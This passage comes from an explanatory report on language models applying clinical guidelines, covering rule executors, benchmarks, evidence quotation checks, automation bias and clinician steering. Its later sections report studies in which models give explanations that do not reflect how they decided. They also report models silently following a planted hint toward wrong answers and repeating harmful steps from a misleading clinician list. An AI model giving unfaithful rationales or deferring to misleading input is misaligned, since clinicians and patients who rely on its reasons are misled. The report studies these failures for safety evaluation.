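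That last figure is lower than the 38.3% the model reached with only a list of scenarios, though the model had the reference stage to work from. A hospital may gain nothing by adding a rule executor to a system that reads its records badly.

Another experiment in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* measured the two changes separately. Replacing free-text descriptions with structured facts raised agreement on the final plan by 9.0 points on average, and moving the staging calculation from the model to code added 2.1 points. So how the model reported the facts mattered more than whether the model or code did the staging.

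Even the full system assigned the exact stage correctly in only 26.9% of cases, compared with 8.1% when the model assigned it. Scenario agreement could still reach 67% because the entry rules depend only on whether the cancer has spread and, if not, on a few broad tumour and lymph node categories. Rules that need only coarse facts can still give the right result when many details are misread.

Separating the steps makes errors easier to locate. In one of the published cases, surgeons had already removed a patient's 1.8 cm tumour, and the patient had cancer in one of two lymph nodes and a targetable mutation. MedDEx recorded the surgery, the node and the mutation, reached the scenario for treatment after surgery, and recommended the same drug as the clinician. A rival system recommended that drug too, but it had missed the cancerous node. A reviewer who read only the two recommendations could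 easily have passed both, but would see the mistake by checking the recorded facts.

### Giving the model the whole guideline

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models with a full guideline in the prompt, and measured how the models reached their answers as well as how often they failed. Their benchmark, MEGA-CDP (August 2026), has 7,458 synthetic test cases drawn from 440 guidelines, about half in English and half in Chinese. A model turned each guideline into a decision tree, listed every path through the tree, and wrote a case to fit each path. The model under test has to set out its own steps and then give a decision, and the path serves as the reference.

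To score the steps, another model rates how well each step in the answer matches each step in the reference path, on a scale that Chen and colleagues convert to run from 0 to 1. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then lines up the two sequences as cheaply as it can without changing the order of either. It may match one step to several. The *pathway consistency cost* is the average mismatch along this alignment:

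cost = (1/K) × the sum of (1 − match score) over the K matched pairs

Suppose the reference path checks age, then weight loss, then a blood test, and the model's answer skips weight loss. Age and the blood test each match, so their mismatch scores are 0. Weight loss has to be paired with one of the model's other steps, which it doesn't match, so its score is 1. The average over the three pairs is 0.33, or 33%. A lower score is better.

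| Model | Correct final decision | Pathway cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% |

GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths more closely than any other model in the test but got fewer final decisions right than Claude or Gemini. Some wrong decisions therefore followed mostly sound paths. Conversely, in one published example from the interactive version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision after leaving out some steps, adding others and taking some in the wrong order.

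More reasoning did not help here either. Two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering, both got 63.0% of decisions right, but the reasoning version had a higher pathway cost (50.2% against 34.3%). Part of that gap may come from the measure, which penalises any step with no counterpart in the reference.

Two annotators judged which path in each of 200 pairs was closer to the reference. The pathway cost agreed with them 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But a path can be sound without being close to the reference. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, point out that several valid paths can lead to the same decision. For example, British and Brazilian cardiology guidelines take a patient with chest pain through different steps to the same blood test. A score based on a single reference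 path penalises the other valid paths.

How much the order of checks matters depends on the rule. When a model counts migraine features, it doesn't matter whether it checks for nausea before light sensitivity. But if a rule puts the danger signs first, the order is part of its meaning. A program follows the order its developers wrote, so they have to decide where order matters, and reviewers can see what they decided.

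MedDEx's developers ran their system on the same cases with Qwen3-8B. Agreement with the reference conclusion was 83.2% when the model worked alone and 96.3% with the executor. They scored answers differently from Chen and colleagues, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The comparison also favors the executor, because its code came from the same decision trees that generated the cases. It does show that an 8-billion-parameter model can judge individual conditions well when each case states every fact it needs. The executor made almost no difference on MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice benchmark, where MedDEx scored 69.7% and the best alternative 69.4%. The rules can leave more than one option open on that benchmark, and the model then has to choose among them.

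### Evidence from larger and newer models

By late 2026, models had become much better at applying a short rule included in the prompt. Between July and October, Epstein tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 142 questions about vaccination, billing, subsidised medicines and similar topics. Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with the relevant clause in the prompt. Accuracy from memory ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. With the clause, error rates ranged from zero to 9.6% on the questions that allowed the comparison.

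This is a strong argument for putting the rule in the prompt, and it weakens the case for an executor when the rule is a single clause. Even Llama 4 Maverick, which had the lowest score from memory, got at least 90% right with the clause, while GPT-5.4 scored 63% on MEGA-CDP with the guideline in the prompt. The two tests differ in many ways. Most obviously, a model given one exact clause doesn't have to find the right passage in a long document or carry a result from one step to the next, and those may be the tasks that models get wrong.

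In Epstein's test, 13 of the 28 models still misapplied a clause that allowed exceptions with the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". They answered that no exception applied, even though the prompt included that wording. Having a program apply the logic would not have solved this problem, because code can't recognise an exceptional circumstance. The drafter would have to make the exception a separate criterion and ask the model to judge it. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys alone, and one turned out to rest on an outdated guideline, so a few of the remaining errors may be faults in the test rather than the models.

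Epstein did not compare models with an executor, but *GuideSkill* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison using models from earlier in the year. It turned diagnostic criteria from guidelines into small programs, one for each disease. A model proposes five possible diagnoses, then extracts the facts that each disease's program needs. Each program grades the support for its diagnosis, from "not supported" to "confirmed". The final ranking gives equal weight to the program's grade and the model's original order.

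Across four sets of cases, GPT-5.4's diagnosis was correct 47.7% of the time unaided, 48.3% with guideline text retrieved into its prompt, and 54.6% with the same material as executable programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 47.9%, 46.9% and 49.9%. The guideline text helped both models little or not at all, while the programs helped GPT-5.4 noticeably and Claude a little. The two weaker models in the study also improved with the programs.

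Diagnosing an unknown disease is harder than applying a known rule, because the retrieved text may concern the wrong disease. The programs also covered the correct diagnosis in only 56.5% of the test cases. Cao and colleagues raised this coverage to 99.5% by having a model write more rules from thousands of solved cases. Accuracy rose again, to about 57% for both models, but an auditor could no longer trace every rule to a guideline.

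### Translating the guideline into code

Models can now draft the executor's code, and the conversion of the two NICE cancer guidelines shows what experts then have to check. One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or new diabetes. In the formal version, the scan follows if the person is at least 60, has lost weight and has between one and seven of the listed symptoms. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, the three reviewing clinicians saw the original sentence, the code and a mechanical restatement of the code in near-English, which a clinician who can't program can compare with the guideline.

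Claude Opus 4.5 did not produce runnable code without worked examples, but it did when given six. Translating the recommendations in three steps was not significantly better than translating them in one, though it left fewer untranslated.

On the 20 pancreatic cancer vignettes, the system had a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.766 (F1 0.825), so it missed almost a quarter of the recommendations it should have made. The developers traced most of the errors to patient facts that the model had overlooked or added, and few to the rules. This fits the MedDEx results. The vignettes triggered only about 64% of the coded rules. Clinicians had approved the remaining rules, but these were not tested on any patient case.

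An earlier experiment had worse results. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) asked three models from 2024 to translate the criteria for four mood disorders into Datalog, a language for writing logical rules. The criteria came from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Kim and Wang ran the programs on 30 hypothetical patients and also asked the models to diagnose the patients directly.

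| Model | Correct by direct diagnosis | Correct by its uncorrected program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Gemini's program gave both the right diagnosis and a wrong one for four more patients. A reader could find the errors in the programs. ICD-11 defines several of these disorders by a "history of" certain episodes, and GPT-4o's program applied this wording literally and ignored the patient's current symptoms. One patient had had a hypomanic episode (a milder form of mania) in the past and was now depressed, which together make bipolar II disorder. The program checked only the past episode and returned no diagnosis. GPT-4o diagnosed the same patient correctly when asked directly.

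Kim and Wang corrected GPT-4o's 107-line program by adding 57 lines and removing 10. Most of the new lines required knowledge of the diagnostic rules, because the program had defined a mixed episode in terms of manic and depressive episodes, whereas ICD-11 gives it separate criteria. The corrected program matched the reference diagnoses for all 30 patients, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Kim and Wang both corrected the program and set those diagnoses. The program also received each patient as a ready-made list of symptoms and durations, so the test did not show whether a model could extract those facts from notes.

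The models in the comparison are now two years old, and Claude Opus 4.5's translation was clearly better, but the lesson that unchecked code can be worse than no code probably still holds. A model that answers directly can draw on what it has learned about depression, while a program has only the conditions that somebody wrote down. With a program, however, an expert can find a mistake and fix it for every future patient.

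Translating guidelines into programs on a large scale leaves out many recommendations. *MedGuideX* started with 4,750 candidate recommendations from American guidelines and ended with 2,793 working programs, or 59%. Some of the others were duplicates or contained no concrete action. Only a model validated the programs, so they still lack a clinical check.

The same project's developers also tested pairs of cases in which changing one fact about a patient should change the guideline's decision. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got both decisions right in 35% of the pairs, and in 51% after training on examples generated by the programs. A correct program gets both decisions right in every pair, provided that it receives the right facts.

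Developers can go further and remove the model from daily use entirely. In *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, Shi and Bucher (2025) used models only to help build a program that reads surgical notes using keywords and would then run without them. The models found 98% to 99% of the passages relevant to wound infections, but only 8% to 10% of the passages they selected matched the human annotations. Many of the extra passages were useful clues that the annotators had not marked. The study covered only the first steps of building such a program, so it gives no accuracy figure for a finished one.

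### Missing facts

Code needs an explicit policy for facts that the record doesn't contain. The language used for the NICE rules treats anything not stated as false. If nobody recorded whether a patient has jaundice, a rule for patients without jaundice will fire. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* acknowledges that this is unsafe with real records and that a working system would have to distinguish absent, unknown and explicitly denied conditions.

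A better policy is to calculate which results are still possible when inputs are missing. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes code that does this for a diagnostic score with eight inputs, tested on a small set of fictional cases. The code returns the range that the score could take. For one patient the range was 3 to 8, which was inconclusive, so the code did not confirm the model's confident diagnosis. For another patient, whose blood count was missing, the range was 7 to 9. Even the lowest possible score was high-risk, so the missing count could not change the result.

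The migraine executor already works this way. A patient with two features met is positive whatever the third is, but if one is met and one is not, the result depends on the third. With a longer rule, a program can test every combination of the unknown items and identify which items are worth asking about.

### How reading errors pass through a count

A program applies the logic without error, but it also uses any wrong verdicts it receives. How many of these lead to wrong decisions depends on the rule and the patient.

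Take a rule that needs two of three features, and suppose that the model reads each feature correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A patient who has exactly two features can get a positive result in two ways. The model may read both of them correctly, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then the third doesn't matter. Or it may miss one of the two and wrongly report the third, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.018. The total is 0.828. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

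| Features the patient has | Correct result | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Positive | 97.2% |
| Two | Positive | 82.8% |
| One | Negative | 17.2% |
| None | Negative | 2.8% |

The rule is more accurate than the individual readings for clear cases and less accurate for borderline ones, so a system's overall accuracy depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that of 100 patients, 10 have three features, 20 have two, 30 have one and 40 have none. On average, the system correctly flags 26.3 of the 30 patients with at least two features, a sensitivity of 88%, and wrongly flags 6.3 of the other 70, a specificity of 91%. If all 30 positive patients had exactly two features, sensitivity would fall to 83% even if the model read each feature just as accurately.

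Other rules are more sensitive to reading errors. If a trial requires ten criteria and the model reads each correctly 90% of the time, it accepts only 35% of eligible patients (0.9^10). To accept 90% of them, it would have to read each criterion correctly about 99% of the time. If a rule instead refers patients for urgent review when any one of seven danger signs is present, a model with 90% accuracy on each sign would refer 52% of patients who have none. In the headache vignettes of Deng and colleagues, reading a single denied sign as present caused unnecessary referrals in this way.

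Errors in real records are unlikely to be independent, because one paragraph copied from an old visit can mislead the model about several features at once. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives a similar example in which three models vote on a question and each is right 85% of the time. The majority is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 11.4% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the review assumes for models of the same family.

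Under the two-of-three rule, correlated errors lower accuracy for some patients and raise it for others. In the extreme case, the model reads all three features correctly for 90% of patients and gets all three wrong for the rest. Every patient then has a 90% chance of the right result. Compared with independent errors, this is worse for patients with three features or none, and better for those with one or two. Developers therefore cannot predict the accuracy of decisions from accuracy on individual criteria alone, and have to measure both.

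Because the executor keeps the separate verdicts, it can at least identify the patients whose result would change if one verdict were wrong. Under the two-of-three rule, these are the patients with one or two features marked as met. In the invented clinic, if errors are independent, this group would include 9.5 of the 10 patients with wrong results. But it would also make up 59 of the 100 patients, so checking only this group by hand would save less than half the work of checking everyone.

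## Checking the quoted evidence and the stated reasons

A rule executor can't correct a misread fact, so somebody has to check the model's verdicts against the record. The quoted passages make this possible, but a passage can mislead in four ways. The model may have altered it or made it up. It may concern another person or another time. It may fall short of what the criterion requires. Or it may be accurate and relevant but contradicted by a passage the model didn't quote. It makes sense to check in that order because software can do most of the work in the early checks but very little in the later ones. The invented note about the 41-year-old bookkeeper, who screened negative for migraine under the repaired rule, can illustrate each check.

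### Whether the quotation is in the record

A program can search the record for the exact words of a quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Their check ignored differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Eleven models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, compared with 69% of those from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Interaction-finder*, a system that extracts biological findings from research papers, located 98% of about 200,000 quotations in their sources and discarded the rest. Guidelines and papers are cleaner than hospital notes, so the rates for patient records may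 be lower, but a program will still catch the failures.

Allowing an ellipsis is risky with patient records. The bookkeeper's note contains the sentence "Light has bothered her since eye surgery last year, no more during headaches than at other times." A model could shorten this to "Light has bothered her … during headaches", which passes the relaxed match but reverses the meaning. Cutting off the beginning of a sentence is just as bad. "Nausea with headaches" appears word for word in the note, but the word before it is "Denies". The software should reject ellipses and show the reviewer the whole sentence, preferably with the sentences around it.

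A quoted sentence can also match the note and still be false. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes from recorded consultations. One note replaced "yesterday" with a specific calendar date, and another reported disturbed sleep that nobody had mentioned. A model applying a rule would quote these errors word for word, so a reviewer would need to check the recording or ask the patient to find them.

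### Whether it concerns this patient and the right time

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that investigate patient records, counts a claim as supported only if the evidence comes from the right patient and visit and fits the right period. Software can check the patient's identity and the note's date because the record stores both. But these checks would accept "Mother had migraine with vomiting", which describes the bookkeeper's mother, and "Missed two days of work last month because of headache", which a doctor copied from a visit a year earlier, because both sentences are in the bookkeeper's file in notes with the right date. A person or a model has to read them in context, and it helps if the output names whose symptom it was and gives the dates of both the event and the note.

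Sometimes a criterion depends entirely on timing. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes a question whose answer depended on the order of a patient's symptoms, first presentation and hospital admission, so a passage that only mentioned the disease would not have answered it.

### Whether it supports the criterion

Models are much worse at choosing quotations that fully support their claims than at copying text. Zhang and colleagues used a model to judge whether the quotations for each claim supported every point in it. The figures below are percentages of all the claims each model made.

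| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Support exists somewhere in the text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the failing quotations supported part of the claim. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. Other quotations supported a weaker recommendation than the claim, or one for a narrower group of patients. The last column shows that the better models had usually read the missing evidence but quoted too little of it. Telling them to support every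 point helped most of them, but some claims still lacked full support. The judging model agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims.

A verdict on one criterion is a smaller claim than most of these sentences, and shorter claims had better support in the same study. But a single criterion can still have several parts. The disability item in the migraine rule requires that headache limited the patient's work, study or necessary tasks for at least a day in the past three months. The sentence about missing two days of work covers everything except the date. The prompt should ask for a passage supporting each part, including the date.

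A model can quote the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on judging the risk of bias in clinical studies. In one example, a model picked out the same sentence as the experts, about a trial being open-label (everyone knew which treatment each patient received), but rated the risk high when the experts rated it low.

Some systems automate this check. *R-GCRED*, a system for depression screening, accepts a reported symptom only if the quotation traces back to the source and its meaning supports the symptom. If the text is inconclusive, the system records the evidence as neutral. People should still check a sample by hand, as the Duke team did with claims cited by Scout, and the sample has to be large enough. In a hand check of 60 *Interaction-finder* extractions, 54 of the passages supported the finding. In *LLM Judges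 Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician checked ten quotations and approved all ten, but a system that is right 90% of the time, as *Interaction-finder* was in its check, would get ten out of ten in about a third of such checks (0.9^10 = 0.35). The clinician's result only makes an accuracy below about 70% unlikely (0.7^10 = 0.03).

### Contrary evidence and missing facts

Suppose the bookkeeper's record also has an April note containing the sentence "Nausea with most headaches since January." A model quotes it and judges the nausea criterion met. The quotation is genuine, concerns her, falls within the three months and supports the criterion. A reviewer who sees only that sentence has no reason to object, but the judgment is wrong because she denied nausea with headaches in May, and under the repaired rule the later note takes precedence.

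The prompt can instruct the model to quote the best evidence against its verdict as well as the evidence for it. A separate call that looks only for contrary passages is probably safer, since it doesn't start from a conclusion. A plain keyword search for "nausea", "sick" and "vomit" takes almost no compute and would have found the May note. All of these methods can still miss evidence.

The problem is worse for the verdict "not documented". A reviewer can read a patient's denial of light sensitivity, but no sentence in a record states that the record doesn't mention it. The only evidence for "not documented" is a search of the whole record, so the output should list the notes the system read, their dates, and what it looked for. *CliniCARE-Bench* measures part of this with a score called retrieval coverage, the share of the required record sources that the system queried for the right patient,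 visit and period. If coverage is incomplete, the system may have returned "not documented" only because it didn't search the relevant sources.

Even with complete coverage of a record, the model may miss evidence. For example, it may read a sentence about drawn curtains without connecting it to light sensitivity. Developers can estimate how often this happens by inserting such sentences into records that lack them and counting how many the system finds. Using a second model to check for missed evidence is a doubtful safeguard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* argues that models are better at confirming what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it omits.

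Models that have to look for evidence also tend to stop too early. In Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 15 models diagnosed 468 cases twice, once with the full case and once requesting findings step by step. Accuracy was 12.75 percentage points lower in the step-by-step version, and a score for the quality of the supporting evidence was 24.36 lower. Zhan and colleagues conclude that some correct diagnoses came without the evidence to justify them. They put this at about 7% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro by subtracting its evidence score from its accuracy. That calculation is unreliable, because it gives a negative percentage for several other models, but evidence quality clearly fell more than accuracy. A system that retrieves a few notes from a long record faces a similar task.

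A model may also fill a gap with an unstated assumption. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. For each condition, it records whether the value came from the patient's record, came from a written policy for missing data, or remains unresolved. A logic program then makes the decision. The developers gave the same policy to two systems in which a model made the decision itself. Even when the developers worked out each missing value in advance and supplied it, the final decisions followed the policy in only 71% to 81% of cases. Missing facts also caused 31 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the reference labels in one test. The labels came with no stated policy, so VERDICT's assumptions could differ from those of the human assessors. A reviewer could see VERDICT's assumptions and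 change them.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A quotation can pass every check even if the model based its decision on something else, such as the word "throbbing" in the teacher's note. The explanation is then *plausible*, because it convinces a reader, but not *faithful*, because it doesn't reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language software in 2020. Turpin et al. and Lanham et al. showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent why a model chose its answer.

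Because reading an explanation closely cannot show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, the usual test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) using 100 medical exam questions. Each model answered and explained its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out the part of the question behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

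*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly small models on 150 exam questions by removing clinical concepts that the models had cited as key factors. On average, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini gave an answer based on DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not.

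These percentages probably overstate the problem. If a patient has all three migraine features and a rule executor needs only two, removing any one feature leaves the result positive. The test would then count none of the features as a real reason, even though the executor used all three. Exam questions often contain more clues than a doctor needs. This may also explain why cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Correct answers tend to come from easy questions with spare clues. A model that is unsure will also sometimes change its answer for no reason, and the test counts that change as evidence of faithfulness.

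The same caution applies to agreement between models. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared 8.8% of their cited concepts, and they warn against treating agreement as confirmation. But a single model's repeated answers to the same question shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, so much of the difference may be in the wording.

Planting a hint avoids the problem of spare clues. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) points out that the experimenter then knows exactly what influenced the answer and only has to check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the line pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without hints, the models had answered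 between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases where it chose the wrong option, and the other two almost never did. These results leave much less room for other explanations than the removal results do. The hint was unusually blunt, but a referral letter can also state a diagnosis outright, as in "Thank you for seeing this patient with migraine".

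Answering exam questions differs from applying a written rule to a patient's record. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that medicine still lacks faithfulness tests on free-text answers and on cases that develop over time. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports the closest experiment so far. After one model rejected patients for a trial, another rewrote each record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, and the matching was run again. If the stated reasons were the real ones, the second run should have found the patients eligible.

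| System | Model | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Direct decision, asked to list what would have to change | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Direct decision | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| Zero-shot matcher from an earlier study | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

A clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of the rewritten records valid, so even a perfectly faithful system might not have scored much above 80%. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from incomplete explanations. If a patient fails two criteria and the model names only one, the stated reason is real, but a patient who corrects it will still be turned away. VERDICT's logic program lists conditions whose change would reverse its decision, so changing them always reverses the decision within its formal version of the case. However,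 a model still reads the record and translates the criteria, and it can get either wrong.

Anyone who writes a plain-text rule can run this kind of test on a small scale. For the bookkeeper, the edits might be:

| Edit to the note | Correct effect |
|---|---|
| Change "Denies nausea with headaches" to "Nausea with most headaches" | Nausea becomes "met" and the screen undetermined |
| Delete "Denies nausea with headaches" | Nausea becomes "not documented" and the screen undetermined |
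| Change "Dull headaches" to "Throbbing headaches" | None |
| Add "Referred with suspected migraine" | None |

If either of the last two edits changes a verdict, the model is using something that isn't in the rule, whatever it quotes.

### Checking the decision without trusting the reasoning

Supporters of plain-text rules can reply that how the model reached its answer doesn't matter much. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Similarly, if the rule requires two features and the record clearly documents both, the screen is positive, even if the model reached that result by recognising the word "throbbing". One criterion in medical device law is also whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, which is separate from how the software arrived at it.

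This reply is sound in a fairly narrow set of cases. The criteria have to be factual, the quotations have to establish every part of them, and somebody has to have looked for contrary evidence. The reviewer also has to be able to repeat the step from the verdicts to the decision, such as a count. A positive migraine screen with two clear quotations qualifies. A verdict of "not documented" doesn't, because the reviewer would have to search the record again. A criterion such as "suspicious back pain" doesn't qualify either, because it leaves the judgment to the model.

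The reply also applies only to decisions that somebody checks. If a hospital screens 10,000 records and reviews only the ones the model flags, nobody looks at the patients it wrongly passed over. For those patients, the hospital depends on the model following the rule, and the quotations from flagged patients are weak evidence that it does. A model that relies on the word "throbbing" will do well on typical notes and miss patients whose doctors describe the pain differently. Faithfulness matters most here because it helps predict how the model will handle the next patient. An executor makes the final step faithful, but the model still produces the individual verdicts.

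### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Even when a decision can be checked, a busy doctor may not check it. The tendency to accept a computer's advice over contrary information is called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

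*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model at all. Since half of the first group's recommendations also had no planted errors, reading a single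 wrong one probably did more harm than these averages suggest.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, with a diagnosis from GPT-4, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

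Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures don't really support this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief standard answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so those radiologists got better advice. In the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. The list of five diagnoses did worst, with radiologists adopting its first entry 80% of the time when both the entry and the explanation were wrong. These figures for wrong advice all come from a handful of cases.

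Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model initially disagreed and one of them was right.

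| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and these physicians often missed the difference. But the numbers are small, and nobody randomised citation quality. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so their ratings were not an independent check of the evidence. Some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then found the citation convincing.

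An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, supports the same conclusion. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. None of these experiments gave doctors a list of criteria with quotations from the patient's record. That format could work better, because comparing one sentence with one criterion is easier than evaluating a whole diagnosis, or worse, if a neat table of quotations makes people feel that somebody has already checked the evidence.

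Warnings that vary from case to case seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both signals together, so we can't tell which one helped, though only the traffic light could direct attention to particular cases. A criteria-based system could use more specific warning signs, such as a verdict without a full quotation or a result that would change if one verdict were wrong.

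*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Clinicians also need to be able to act on their doubts. In interviews that Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed, eight Dutch clinicians wanted guidance on what to do with an AI system's output more than technical detail about how the system worked. They also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors.

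### How clinicians' opinions steer the model

Clinicians' suggestions can also influence a model's answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked on a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. The other imitated an inexperienced doctor who had missed the diagnosis and proposed steps that could harm the patient.

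With the expert's list, every model included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain was surely copying, since the answer was on the list, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. With the misleading list, the models included the correct diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The fall was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting didn't fall.

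Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and tested a filter that kept only the steps a model repeated in more than half of the runs. The models also repeated many of the harmful steps, which clinicians had graded by how badly they could hurt the patient.

| Worst likely harm | Harmful steps repeated | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
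| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

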